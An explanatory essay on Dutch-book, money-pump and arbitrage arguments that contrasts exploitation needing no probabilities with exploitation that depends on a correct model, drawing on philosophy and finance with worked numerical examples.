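# Model-free and model-dependent exploitation arguments for rational agency

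## What is an exploitation argument, and what does the exploiter need to know?

An exploitation argument is an argument that some pattern of belief or preference is irrational because an agent with that pattern would accept trades that leave it worse off for nothing in return. Dutch-book arguments concern beliefs, and philosophers use them to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey sketched the Dutch-book argument in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti proved a classic version of the theorem behind it in 1937. Money-pump arguments concern preferences, and their best-known target is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A closely related idea in economics is arbitrage, which is profit without risk.

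Each of these arguments involves an exploiter who offers the trades and gains what the agent loses. What the exploiter must get right about the world and the agent in order to profit varies a good deal between kinds of trade.

### Beliefs as prices

Dutch-book reasoning starts by using the prices at which an agent would bet to measure its confidence. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number, normally between 0 and 1. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. On the definition Hájek sets out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence *p* in the statement exactly when it values the ticket at *p* dollars, so that it is equally willing to buy or sell at that price. Someone with credence one half in heads would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents.

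A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at its own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Such a set exists whenever the agent's prices break the rules of probability. This result is called the Dutch book theorem, and its proof gives a method for constructing the bets for each rule that the prices might break.

Probabilities cannot be negative. An agent that values a ticket at minus 10 cents will pay someone 10 cents to take it, and may owe that person a dollar later. A certain truth has probability 1, so an agent that prices a ticket on "rain or no rain" at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and then have to pay out a dollar. The probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent prices a win for one horse at 20 cents, a win for another horse at 30, and a ticket that pays if either of them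 wins at 60. The exploiter sells the agent the combined ticket for 60 cents, buys the two single tickets for 50 and keeps 10 cents. If either horse wins, the exploiter collects a dollar on that horse's ticket, which covers the dollar it owes on the combined ticket.

As Hájek points out, a guaranteed loss for agents who break the rules of probability would be little reason to obey them if agents who obey them faced one too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem, which says that if an agent's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Beliefs are coherent when they are consistent with some single probability distribution. Together, the two theorems show that an agent is safe from a Dutch book exactly when its beliefs are coherent.

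### Two agents and a rain ticket

Suppose an agent trades two kinds of ticket at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. An exploiter sells the agent one of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the exploiter hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents without needing any opinion about the weather.

Agent B prices the same tickets at 60 cents for rain and 40 cents for dry. An exploiter who sells B one of each takes in $1 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. No other combination guarantees a profit either. If the exploiter sells B *x* rain tickets and *y* dry tickets (a negative number meaning a purchase), the profit is 0.4(*y* − *x*) dollars if it rains and 0.6(*x* − *y*) dollars if it stays dry. When one of these is positive, the other is negative.

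An exploiter who wants B's money therefore has to estimate the chance of rain. One who thinks rain is 50% likely can sell B the rain ticket alone for 60 cents, expecting to pay out 50 cents and make 10. But the exploiter loses 40 cents if it rains, and loses 10 cents on average if the true chance of rain is 70%.

| The exploiter's trade | Rain | No rain | Average if the chance of rain is 50% | Average if it is 70% |
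|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell both tickets to A | +20¢ | +20¢ | +20¢ | +20¢ |
| Sell both tickets to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell only the rain ticket to B | −40¢ | +60¢ | +10¢ | −10¢ |

Agent A suffers a sure loss, meaning a loss in every possible outcome. Agent B suffers at most an expected loss, meaning a loss on average under a stated probability distribution, though the actual result may be a gain. Exploitation is model-free when its profit does not depend on the outcomes' probabilities, and model-dependent when it is profitable only if the exploiter's probabilities are close enough to the truth. The distinction is old in insurance. Hájek quotes John Maynard Keynes, who reported around 1920 that underwriters consider a risk insurable either because they can estimate its probability within narrow limits or because they can make a "book" that covers every possibility.

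The exploiter's estimate can be "close enough" without being very accurate. An exploiter who puts rain at 50% still makes money on average selling to B at 60 cents if the true chance is 55%, or anything else below 60%. The estimate only needs to be on the same side of B's price as the true chance. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove a more general result of this kind for agents that learn from evidence using the wrong probabilities. A bookmaker whose own probabilities are somewhat off can still profit on average, provided the disagreement with the agent is large enough compared with the bookmaker's error. They use "Dutch book" more broadly than is traditional, for bets that lose on average, and call a sure loss a "deterministic" Dutch book.

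A bet can also have an expected loss across a range of probabilities. Suppose that the true chance of rain must lie between 30% and 50%. An exploiter who sells B the rain ticket for 59 cents expects to gain at least 9 cents whatever the true chance is, while B, by its own credence, expects to gain one cent. *An almost-Dutch Book argument for the Principal Principle* (2018), a post on a philosophy blog, proves the general case. If an agent's credences are coherent but lie outside the range spanned by the possible objective chances, there is a package of bets that the agent finds favourable but that loses on average under every one of those chances. This is stronger than an ordinary difference of opinion, but it is not a Dutch book, because the exploiter loses 41 cents if it rains. The expected profit also depends on the range being correct.

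Agent B may be right about the weather. An agent's beliefs can be coherent, meaning that they fit together, without fitting the facts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but coherent. A test of coherence therefore needs only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, not a record of what happened. The paper measures incoherence as the largest profit that an exploiter can guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest gap on any single event. For Agent A, the nearest coherent prices are 50 and 50, a gap of 10 cents on each ticket. This matches the guaranteed profit of 20 cents on two $1 tickets, or 10 cents per dollar.

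### The money pump

Preferences can lead to a loss even without bets. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, opens with the example of a new professor who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. But the professor prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, for the prestige, and prefers the original full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

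No probability enters into it. The dean does have to know the preferences, and in the story a "little birdie" has supplied them.

The book defines a money-pump argument more strictly than the story suggests. It requires that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. If the exploiter relies on information the agent lacks, the agent's loss need not be a sign of irrationality. The dean's scheme fails this test because a professor who foresees all three offers will stop at the assistant professorship, knowing that the second swap leads to the third, and so back to the first contract with less money. The book constructs other sequences of offers to exploit agents who look ahead.

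### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

The two kinds of argument share a form. A defect in an agent's beliefs or preferences leads it to find each trade in a set acceptable, but the trades together produce a loss. The defect is therefore irrational. In Hájek's version for beliefs, the premises are that credences match betting prices, that incoherent prices permit a Dutch book, that an agent with such prices is therefore susceptible to losses whatever happens, and that this susceptibility is irrational.

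The theorem is the only step of the argument that is beyond dispute. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses an objection to the step before it, which links credences to prices. The objection is that an agent ought to pay whatever price maximises its expected utility, and this often differs from the price the argument assumes. The step from sure loss to irrationality is also disputed. Agent A will sell at 60 cents as readily as it buys, so a benefactor could purchase both tickets from it and leave it 20 cents richer for certain. Incoherent prices therefore expose an agent to sure gains as much as to sure losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also points out that an agent may never meet a clever bookmaker or may refuse to bet. A sure loss can even be preferable to a probable one. Hájek,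 for example, would rather lose a penny for certain than run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

One reply, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the loss only illustrates a fault the agent already had. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes the fault as giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. The bettor sells the thing to the agent at the higher price and buys it back at the lower. Agent A, for instance, pays $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar when it comes as two weather tickets. In Armendt's deliberately artificial scenario, the agent commits itself to bets of any size at its announced odds, and the bettor knows those odds but knows nothing about the world that the agent does not. Such bettors are rare, but that does not matter if the point is to display an inconsistency.

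That reply defends the claim that incoherence is a flaw, but it does much less to defend predictions about what will happen to incoherent agents. Some writers on artificial intelligence make such predictions. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) discusses why a sufficiently advanced AI would decide by expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique, reconstructs the usual inference: agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative, advanced systems will not choose such strategies, and so they will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

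### What the exploiter may have to get right

For a trade to pay, the exploiter may have to be right about as many as four things: the probabilities of the outcomes, which outcomes are possible, how the agent will behave, and whether the position can be funded and payment enforced until the bets settle. The exploiter need not know any of this in the ordinary sense. Hájek observes that a "bumbling idiot" could sell someone a Dutch book by accident. Catonini and Lanzani add that a bookmaker may find one by trial and error, and that an agent in a financial market may assemble its own losing portfolio without a bookmaker.

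Probabilities matter to someone who trades with Agent B, but not to someone who sells both tickets to Agent A. Even an exploiter who knew for certain that tomorrow would be dry, and could therefore take 60 cents from B, would not have a Dutch book, because B would have won had it rained. "Model-free" means that the exploiter doesn't need the right probabilities, but the other three requirements still apply.

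A supposedly certain profit most easily fails when the exploiter's list of possible outcomes is wrong. The 20-cent profit from Agent A depends on exactly one ticket paying. Suppose the rain ticket settles by a gauge at the airport and the dry ticket by a gauge in town. If it rains only at the airport, both tickets pay, and the exploiter, who collected $1.20, owes $2. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what "sure" means. Someone who is unsure whether water is H₂O and bets a little against it loses in every genuinely possible world, though their reasoning may be faultless. The exploiter can also lack the necessary logical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cases in which making a book against an agent would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

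The exploiter needs a behaviour model, a set of assumptions about what the agent will accept now and later. Someone willing to accept either of two bets need not be willing to accept both. In the encyclopedia's example, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might stake $2 on either bet but will not stake $4 on the pair and risk walking home. If an exploiter sells Agent A the rain ticket and A then no longer wants the dry one, the exploiter is left with a plain bet on the weather, in the same position as someone trading with Agent B.

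The theorem concerns what happens once the bets have been placed and paid, but in practice bets usually take time to settle, so selling a ticket is different from buying one. When the exploiter sells to Agent A, he receives $1.20 today and owes $1 tomorrow. If A had priced each ticket at 40 cents, the exploiter would have bought both, paying 80 cents today to receive $1 tomorrow. The profit would still be 20 cents whatever the weather, but the exploiter would need to have the 80 cents, be able to do without it until tomorrow, and be able to make A pay.

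## How does finance separate riskless arbitrage from bets on a model?

A pure arbitrage is a trade that needs no capital, cannot lose money and may make some. This is weaker than a Dutch book, which guarantees a gain. Suppose a market sells the rain ticket for $1 and gives the dry ticket away. Taking the free ticket is a pure arbitrage, since it costs nothing and pays $1 if the day is dry. It is not a Dutch book, because the holder gains nothing on a wet day.

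Even this trade depends on the opinion that a dry day is possible. If it isn't, the free ticket is worthless and there is no arbitrage. Traders use "arbitrage" both for deals that assume only that some outcome is possible and for deals that need an accurate forecast.

### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of asset pricing connects arbitrage with probability. In its simplest version, people trade assets today, the assets pay off on one later date, the list of possible outcomes is finite and interest is zero. The market is then free of arbitrage exactly when there is a probability distribution Q that gives every outcome a positive probability and satisfies, for each asset,

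price today = sum over all outcomes of (Q's probability of the outcome × the asset's payoff in it).

*Pointwise Arbitrage Pricing Theory in Discrete Time* (Burzoni, Frittelli and colleagues, 2018) credits the intuition to de Finetti's work on coherence, and it closely resembles the Dutch book theorem.

Half of the proof is short. If Q exists, a portfolio that costs nothing has an average payoff of zero under Q. If the portfolio also never loses money, it cannot gain in any outcome, because every outcome has positive probability under Q and a gain in even one would raise the average above zero.

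The other half has a geometric proof, which *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) checks by computer. The gain from a trade can be written as a list with one number for each outcome. The gains available at zero cost form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. If there is no arbitrage, the only list in that space with no negative entries is all zeros, so a hyperplane separates the space from every other list with no negative entries. The hyperplane's coefficients, rescaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities in Q.

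The rain tickets illustrate this in two dimensions. Agent B trades the rain ticket at 60 cents and the dry ticket at 40, so every trade with B gains some multiple of (0.4, −0.6), where the first number is the gain in dollars if it rains and the second is the gain if it doesn't. The direction perpendicular to these gains is (0.6, 0.4), so Q matches B's own prices. Agent A trades both tickets at 60 cents. Trades with A can produce any pair of gains, including 20 cents whether or not it rains, so no Q exists.

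Q is a set of weights that reproduces the prices, and it need not be anyone's forecast. Such weights exist for B's prices even if the true chance of rain is 50%.

### What the reference probability does

A share price can end at so many values that no distribution gives each of them a positive probability. The usual remedy is to fix a reference probability P. An arbitrage is then a trade that costs nothing and, under P, has probability 1 of avoiding a loss and a positive probability of making a gain. With this definition, the theorem becomes that there is no arbitrage exactly when some Q reproduces the prices and assigns probability zero to exactly the same events as P.

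The theorem uses P only to determine which outcomes are possible. A trader who thinks a share is 99% likely to rise and one who thinks it 99% likely to fall will agree on which trades are arbitrages, because both consider a rise and a fall possible. A trader who gives a fall zero probability will disagree with them, and will count borrowing to buy the share as an arbitrage.

Riedel (2018), in *Finance without Probabilistic Prior Assumptions*, objects that this remaining role is large. By fixing the null events, P determines which "black swan events" get a price of zero, "even if they should not". Riedel drops P and instead requires each asset's payoff to vary continuously with the state of the world. An arbitrage must now avoid a loss in every state and gain in at least one. Because payoffs are continuous, a gain in one state means a gain in all the states close to it. Without assuming any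 probabilities, Riedel therefore shows that the market is free of arbitrage exactly when some Q reproduces the prices and gives every such neighbourhood of states a positive probability.

### Three verdicts on a list of option prices

Option prices are a good place to look for trades that need no forecast, because many options depend on the same share. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share on a given date at a fixed price, called the strike. A call with a strike of $100 pays $20 if the share is worth $120 on that date, and nothing if it is worth $100 or less.

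Davis and Hobson (2004), in *The Range of Traded Option Prices*, ask what a trader can conclude from a finite list of call prices without a model of how the share price will move. They assume that anyone can trade any amount without trading costs and borrow or lend at the same rate, and that interest rates and dividends are known in advance. For calls that all expire on the same date, they prove that every list falls into one of three cases.

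Some price lists fit a model that has no arbitrage. Suppose the interest rate is zero, a share that pays no dividends costs $102, and calls on it at strikes of $90, $100 and $110 cost $12, $6 and $2. In the model, the share ends at $90 with probability 40%, and at $100, $110 and $120 with probability 20% each. Its average final price is $102, and the calls' average payoffs are $12, $6 and $2. If those four outcomes are all possible, then by the easy half of the fundamental theorem, no trade at these prices can make a gain without any risk of loss.

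If the price of the middle call rises from $6 to $8, a trader can buy the calls at 90 and 110 for $14 and sell two calls at 100 for $16, keeping $2. If the share ends at or below 90, none of the calls pays. Between 90 and 100, the position pays a dollar for each dollar the share ends above 90, up to $10. Between 100 and 110, each further dollar earns the trader one dollar on the 90 call but loses two on the sold calls, so the payoff falls to zero at 110. Above 110, the 110 call offsets any further loss, and the payoff stays at zero. The trader therefore keeps the $2 at any final price and may collect up to $10 more.

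Traders call this position a butterfly spread. It is an example of what Davis and Hobson call model-independent arbitrage, because the trader receives money at the start and can never owe anything on balance afterwards. Their proof also links it to a familiar fault, prices that imply a negative probability. One tenth of the butterfly pays $1 if the share ends at 100 and nothing if it ends at either of the neighbouring strikes, so it works much like a ticket on "the share ends at 100". At these prices, that ticket costs minus 20 cents.

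A model-independent trade may require action later. *Convex Order and Arbitrage* (2025), which adopts Davis and Hobson's definition, gives the calendar spread as an example. Suppose a call at $100 costs $5 if it expires in June and $4 if it expires in September, again with no interest or dividends. The trader sells the June call, buys the September call and keeps $1. If the share is at or below $100 in June, the June call expires worthless. If the share is at $130, the trader owes $30, borrows a share, sells it for $130 and has $100 left after paying. In September the trader must buy a share to return to the lender. This costs at most $100, because the September call covers anything above that. The trader doesn't need a forecast, but must be able to borrow a share in June.

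Some lists of prices fit neither of these two cases, though Davis and Hobson had hoped that the two would cover every list. Suppose the share costs $95 and the calls at 100 and 110 both cost $3. These prices must be wrong, because the 100 call is worth more than the 110 call if the share can end above 100, and both calls are worth nothing if it can't.

The trade that exploits the mistake depends on whether the share can end above 100. If it can, a trader can buy the 100 call and sell the 110 call. The pair costs nothing, never loses money, and pays up to $10 if the share ends above 100. If it cannot, the trader can sell a call and keep the $3, since nobody will ever exercise it. Davis and Hobson call this situation a weak arbitrage: there is certainly a mistake to exploit, but the trader has to know which events are null before choosing the trade.

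A trader can combine the two trades by selling one 100 call for $3 and buying ten of the free pairs as protection. If the share ends below 100, the trader keeps the $3. If it ends higher, the ten pairs pay up to $100, and the trader loses money only if the share ends above 203. With 100 pairs, losses begin above 1,103. Buying more pairs raises this threshold but never eliminates the risk of loss, and Davis and Hobson prove that no other combination does either. If the trader could be sure that the share price would stay below some ceiling, however high, they could buy enough pairs to guarantee a profit.

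### Buying out the uncertain case

In the weak case, no Q fits the prices, yet no single trade wins in every outcome. This makes a theorem without a reference probability harder to prove. In *A Model-Free Version of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Acciaio, Beiglböck and colleagues (2013) restore the equivalence between the absence of arbitrage and the existence of Q by adding an asset to the market. They define an arbitrage as a zero-cost trade that gains in every possible scenario, with no null events excluded. They then assume that traders can buy an option whose payoff divided by the share price goes to infinity as the share price rises. Under some further conditions on the payoffs, there is no arbitrage exactly when a suitable Q exists.

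Suppose the example with the two $3 calls also includes such an option, which pays the square of the final share price and costs $12,000. The trader sells one 100 call for $3, buys one ten-thousandth of the square option for $1.20, and takes 990 of the free pairs. The pairs cover the sold call up to a share price of 10,000. Beyond that, the fraction of the square option pays at least as much as the share is worth, which is more than the trader owes. The trader therefore keeps at least $1.80 in every scenario, without having to be sure that the share price has a ceiling. Acciaio and colleagues describe the extra option as insurance against high values of the share, and its price can be very high so long as it is finite.

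Burzoni and colleagues start from the set of scenarios that a trader considers possible, which they treat as the trader's model. This set may contain every conceivable price path or far fewer. They attribute the failure in the weak case to disagreement among traders, who may all agree that the prices make no sense but disagree about why. Their theorem recovers the equivalence by combining the traders' strategies into one, but the combined strategy may use more information than the price history contains. They also show that choosing a reference probability amounts to choosing a suitable set of scenarios, so the versions of the theorem with and without P differ less than their names suggest. They regard even the so-called model-independent setting as a modelling choice, though one with very weak assumptions.

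In the 1970s Robert Merton pointed out that assumptions weak enough for everyone to accept usually leave too wide a range of possible prices to be useful in practice. Ruling out scenarios narrows the range, so more market prices fall outside it and look like opportunities. A trader who rules out more scenarios will therefore find more trades that look riskless, but can be wrong about more of them.

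### Statistical arbitrage over the long run

Practitioners also use the word "arbitrage" for trades that can lose money. The classic case is pairs trading, in which a trader finds two shares that usually move together, waits until their prices drift apart, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one short. The trade makes money if the gap closes. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, made many bets that price gaps would close. *Robust Arbitrage Conditions for Financial Markets* (2020) reports that statistical arbitrage has no universal definition, but two formal ones have had a lasting influence.

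Hogan, Jarrow, Teo and Warachka proposed a definition in 2004 that concerns what happens in the long run. Jarrow, Teo and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Arbitrage and Market Efficiency*, restate it. Let v(n) be the total profit after n periods, discounted to today's money, from a strategy that starts with nothing and takes in no outside funds. The strategy is a statistical arbitrage if, under the probability P that governs its profits,

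- v(0) = 0;
- the expected value of v(n) has a positive limit as n grows;
- the probability that v(n) is negative tends to zero;
- the variance of v(n), divided by n, tends to zero. (This condition applies only if a loss remains possible at every finite time.)

A pure arbitrage meets these conditions as a special case, because the trader can bank the profit once it is certain and stop trading.

Suppose that each day has a 50% chance of rain, independently of other days, and that an exploiter sells one rain ticket a day to Agent B, who trades it at 60 cents. The exploiter has an even chance of losing on the first day. After 100 days the expected total profit is $10 and the chance of being behind is about 2%, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero. Yet this isn't a statistical arbitrage, because the variance of the total profit grows by the same amount each day, so its average over time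 stays constant. The exploiter can satisfy the last condition by slowly reducing the stakes, for instance in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of days. The expected total profit then still grows without limit, but its variance grows more slowly than time.

This depends on P. If the true chance of rain is 70%, the same 100 tickets lose $10 on average, and the probability of a loss tends to one as the number of tickets grows. Repeating the bet makes the exploiter more certain to get whichever result the true probabilities imply. The days must also be independent, since a long wet season could cause a loss even if half of all days are dry.

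Göncü (2014), in *Statistical Arbitrage in the Black-Scholes Framework*, finds the same dependence in a standard model of share prices. The trader borrows to buy a share and sells it once it is worth, say, 5% more than the debt. The probability of loss tends to zero only if the share's expected growth rate exceeds the interest rate by at least half the square of its volatility. With interest at 4% and volatility at 20%, expected growth must be at least 6% a year. At 16% growth, Göncü's own example, the trader is almost certain to reach the target eventually. At 5% growth, Göncü's formula gives a 2.4% chance that the share never gets there. A trader seeking a 5% gain would then lose almost the whole purchase price, because the share's value falls towards zero relative to the debt.

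A trader would have trouble telling these shares apart. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) considers an investor who allows for every growth rate that the data have not ruled out and prepares for the worst of them. This investor holds no shares until the data cover more than (z/SR)² years, where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio (the expected return above interest divided by the volatility) and z sets how cautious the investor is. At the conventional z of 1.96, the investor needs nearly 11 years of data for Göncü's share, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, and about 43 years for a share with a ratio of 0.3.

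Few opportunities last until the evidence for them is conclusive. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) considers how evidence builds up while the opportunity fades. A large mispricing may vanish before anyone can be confident in it, so a smaller one that lasts longer can be the better prospect.

Jarrow and colleagues have evidence that some strategies qualify. They tested trading rules, such as buying recent winners and selling recent losers, on American shares from 1965 to 2000, and over half of the rules passed. But a limit concerns an endless future, so to draw conclusions about it from 35 years of data, they assume that the mean and variability of profits follow a particular formula over time and will continue to do so. They also note that investors with little capital or little time have reason to worry about losses along the way. Finally, they replace the original condition on variance,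 which penalises a strategy for unexpectedly large gains, with one that does not.

Some of this literature uses "model-free" in a different sense, to mean that a test doesn't rely on an economic theory of fair returns. The usual test of market efficiency compares a strategy's return with the fair return for its risk under some economic theory, so a surprising result may only mean that the theory is wrong. The 2004 definition doesn't need such a theory, but it still needs the right P, so it describes model-dependent exploitation by the standard used for the rain tickets.

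### Statistical arbitrage at a fixed date

*Statistical Arbitrage and Securities Prices* (Bondarenko, 2003) defines a statistical arbitrage as a trading strategy with a fixed end date that costs nothing, has a positive expected payoff, and has an expected payoff of at least zero given each possible final state of the economy. The strategy can lose money, but among outcomes with the same final state, the gains must at least offset the losses on average.

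A share costs $100 and moves up or down by $10 on each of two days. It ends at $120, $100 or $80, and there are two ways to end at $100. A trader borrows money to buy one share, sells two after the first day, and is then one share short. If both moves are in the same direction, the gains and losses cancel. The trader makes $20 if the share goes up and then down, and loses $20 if it goes down and then up.

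The strategy is a statistical arbitrage if up-then-down is more likely than down-then-up. If their chances are 30% and 20%, the trader makes $4 on average when the share ends at 100. The chances of ending at 120 or 80 don't affect the sign of the profit. Rein, Rüschendorf and Schmidt (2019) prove in *Generalized statistical arbitrage concepts and related gain strategies* that only the ratio between the probabilities of the two middle paths matters in two-step markets of this form. The trader needs far less than a full forecast, but will lose on average if they are wrong about which middle path is more likely.

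Rein and colleagues also generalize Bondarenko's definition, requiring the average profit to be non-negative given some chosen information about what happened. If that information is the entire history, there is nothing left to average over and the definition becomes ordinary arbitrage. If there is no information, any bet with a positive expected profit qualifies. Bondarenko's definition lies in between because it uses only the final state.

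Bondarenko mainly wanted to test markets. If the ratio of Q's probability to the true probability depends only on the final state, not on the path to it, there can be no statistical arbitrage of this kind. Bondarenko used this to derive a restriction on prices that holds even when investors' beliefs are mistaken. Bondarenko also claimed the converse, that a market without statistical arbitrage must have such a ratio, but Rein and colleagues constructed a counterexample with six possible paths.

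### Allowing for a wrong model

The obvious danger in all these trades is being wrong about P. Göncü and Akyildirim, in *Statistical Arbitrage with Pairs Trading*, prove that pairs trading is a statistical arbitrage if the gap between two prices keeps returning to a known level. When that level and the gap's volatility are uncertain, this is no longer guaranteed, though the long-run chance of loss stays within a bound that depends on how precisely the trader has estimated them. In actual trading, profits from statistical arbitrage have fallen, which Stephenson, Vanstone and Hahn (2021), in *A Unifying Model for Statistical Arbitrage*, attribute largely to a growing share of gaps that never close.

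One response is to evaluate a strategy under many models at once. Neufeld, Sester and Yin (2022), in *Detecting data-driven robust statistical arbitrage strategies with deep neural networks*, replace P with a set of distributions. After trading costs, a strategy's average profit given the final prices must be at least zero under every distribution in the set, and its overall average profit must be positive under at least one. To build the set, they start with a distribution that gives each sequence of past returns equal probability, then add distributions within a certain distance of it, measured by how much probability has to be moved and how far. A neural network searches for strategies, with a penalty for any that fail under a sample of these distributions. In their tests, the strategies made money in portfolios of up to 50 shares and in periods when pairs trading failed.

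The approach that Neufeld and colleagues call "model-free and entirely data-driven" guarantees a profit only on average, and only if the assumed range of probabilities is right. An exploiter who knows only a range for the chance of rain has the same kind of guarantee. A wider range gives more protection but leaves fewer trades. *Robust Arbitrage Conditions for Financial Markets* sets out to calculate the best and worst levels of statistical arbitrage as the permitted distance grows. Past data can suggest a distance, but the trader has to choose it, and the future may lie outside it.

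The table shows what a trader relies on in each kind of arbitrage. Even if a trader cannot lose money at the final date, they may need funds to hold the position until then.

| Kind of arbitrage | What it offers | What it presupposes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, with a reference probability | No loss and a possible gain, except in null events | The right null events | A supposedly impossible event happens |
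| Model-independent | Money at the start and nothing to pay on balance later | Contracts that settle as written, free trading, known interest and dividends | Trading costs, a default, or no shares to borrow |
| Weak | No loss and a possible gain, once the trader picks the right trade | Knowledge of whether the share can pass a certain price | The trader sells a call that was "sure" to expire worthless, and the share soars |
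| Statistical, Hogan and co-authors | A chance of loss that shrinks to zero in the long run | The right long-run behaviour of profits, and time to wait | The edge was never there, or it fades, or the money runs out first |
| Statistical, Bondarenko | An average profit of at least zero for each final state | The relative chances of different paths to the same end | The trader misjudges those chances, or judges them correctly and is unlucky |
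| Robust statistical | An average profit of at least zero under every distribution in a set | A set that includes the truth | The truth lies outside the set, or the trader is unlucky |

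## Does a Dutch book need the right probabilities?

When an agent prices finitely many events incoherently, an exploiter can profit without knowing how likely any of them is. One calculation proves de Finetti's theorem and its converse, and shows how large the guaranteed profit can be.

### The size of the guaranteed profit

Suppose A and B cannot both happen. An agent prices a $1 ticket on A at 50 cents, one on B at 30 cents, and one on "A or B" at 90 cents. As with the two horses, the exploiter buys the first two for 80 cents, sells the third for 90 cents, and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. The trade involves three $1 tickets, so the profit is 3.3 cents per dollar staked.

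To show that no other set of bets does better, Andrews and Sarkar use a standard duality argument. Let the exploiter divide a total stake of $1 among the tickets in any way, buying some and selling others. Every probability distribution over the outcomes implies a coherent price for each ticket. Under that distribution, the exploiter's average profit is

sum over all tickets of (stake × (coherent price − agent's price)),

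where a sale counts as a negative stake.

The exploiter's profit in the worst outcome equals its lowest average profit under any distribution. The average cannot be lower than the profit in the worst outcome, and the two are equal when the distribution gives that outcome probability 1. Finding the best guarantee is therefore like playing a game in which the exploiter chooses stakes to raise the average profit and an opponent chooses a distribution to lower it.

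By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference here who moves first, so let the opponent do so. The exploiter now knows the distribution, and does best by putting the whole dollar on the ticket whose coherent price is furthest from the agent's price. The profit is the gap between the two. The opponent, expecting this, picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. Hence

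largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked = largest gap on any one ticket between the agent's prices and the nearest coherent prices.

This is zero if the agent's prices are coherent and positive if they are not, which proves the theorem and its converse.

In the example, the nearest coherent prices are 53.3 cents for A, 33.3 for B and 86.7 for "A or B", each 3.3 cents from the agent's price. Moving every price by less than that would not be enough, because A and B would still total less than 86.7 cents and "A or B" would still be priced at more than 86.7.

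The distributions in this proof are only the imaginary opponent's moves. The exploiter needs the agent's prices and a table of which tickets pay in which outcomes, from which a computer can find the best stakes. But the proof also shows how not knowing the true probabilities can reduce the exploiter's profit. Whatever those probabilities are, at least one of the agent's three prices is wrong by at least 3.3 cents. If the exploiter knew that the true chances were 50%, 30% and 80%, it could put its whole stake on selling "A or B" and expect 10 cents per dollar staked. Because it doesn't know which price is wrong, it has to spread its stake over all three.

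The measure also depends on which tickets the agent prices. The prices for A and B are coherent on their own, and the fault appears only with the third ticket. Pricing tickets on more events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar found the same fault in a language model. It assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of a share's return, but 81.67% to the combined range.

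Coherence often leaves an agent free to choose among many prices. Suppose an agent prices a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is windy at 70 cents. It can then coherently price a $1 ticket on "rain and wind" anywhere from 30 to 60 cents. *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) gives the general rule. The highest coherent price is the cost of the cheapest combination of existing tickets that always pays at least as much as the new one, and the lowest is the cost of the most expensive combination that never pays more. An exploiter can be sure of a profit if the agent prices the new ticket at 25 or 65 cents, but to profit from a price of 45 cents it needs an opinion about how often rain and wind occur together.

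### What the exploiter still takes for granted

The payoff table has to be right, as the example of the two rain gauges showed. Suppose a similar mismatch makes the "A or B" ticket pay alone, which turns the 10-cent profit into a 90-cent loss. If there is more than a 10% chance of this, the trade loses money on average. The exploiter doesn't need the probabilities of A and B, but it does need to think a mistake in the table is unlikely.

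A bet can also be settled only if someone can establish what happened. Even a ticket on "A or not A" may pay nothing if nobody ever finds out whether A occurred. Hájek reports Brian Weatherson's argument that, because bets need verified outcomes, the logic behind a Dutch book should be intuitionistic, meaning that "A or not A" is not automatically true. An agent that prices such a ticket at 90 cents may just be allowing for bets that never settle.

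The argument also assumes that the agent will buy or sell at a price equal to its credence, which can fail when its credences don't sum to 100%. Suppose Agent A has credence 60% in rain and 60% in no rain. If A pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, it gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. The usual calculation weights the gain by 60% and the loss by 40%, and finds the bet fair. But A's credence in no rain is 60%, not 40%. Weighting both results by A's actual credences makes 50 cents the fair price for each ticket, and at those prices there is no Dutch book.

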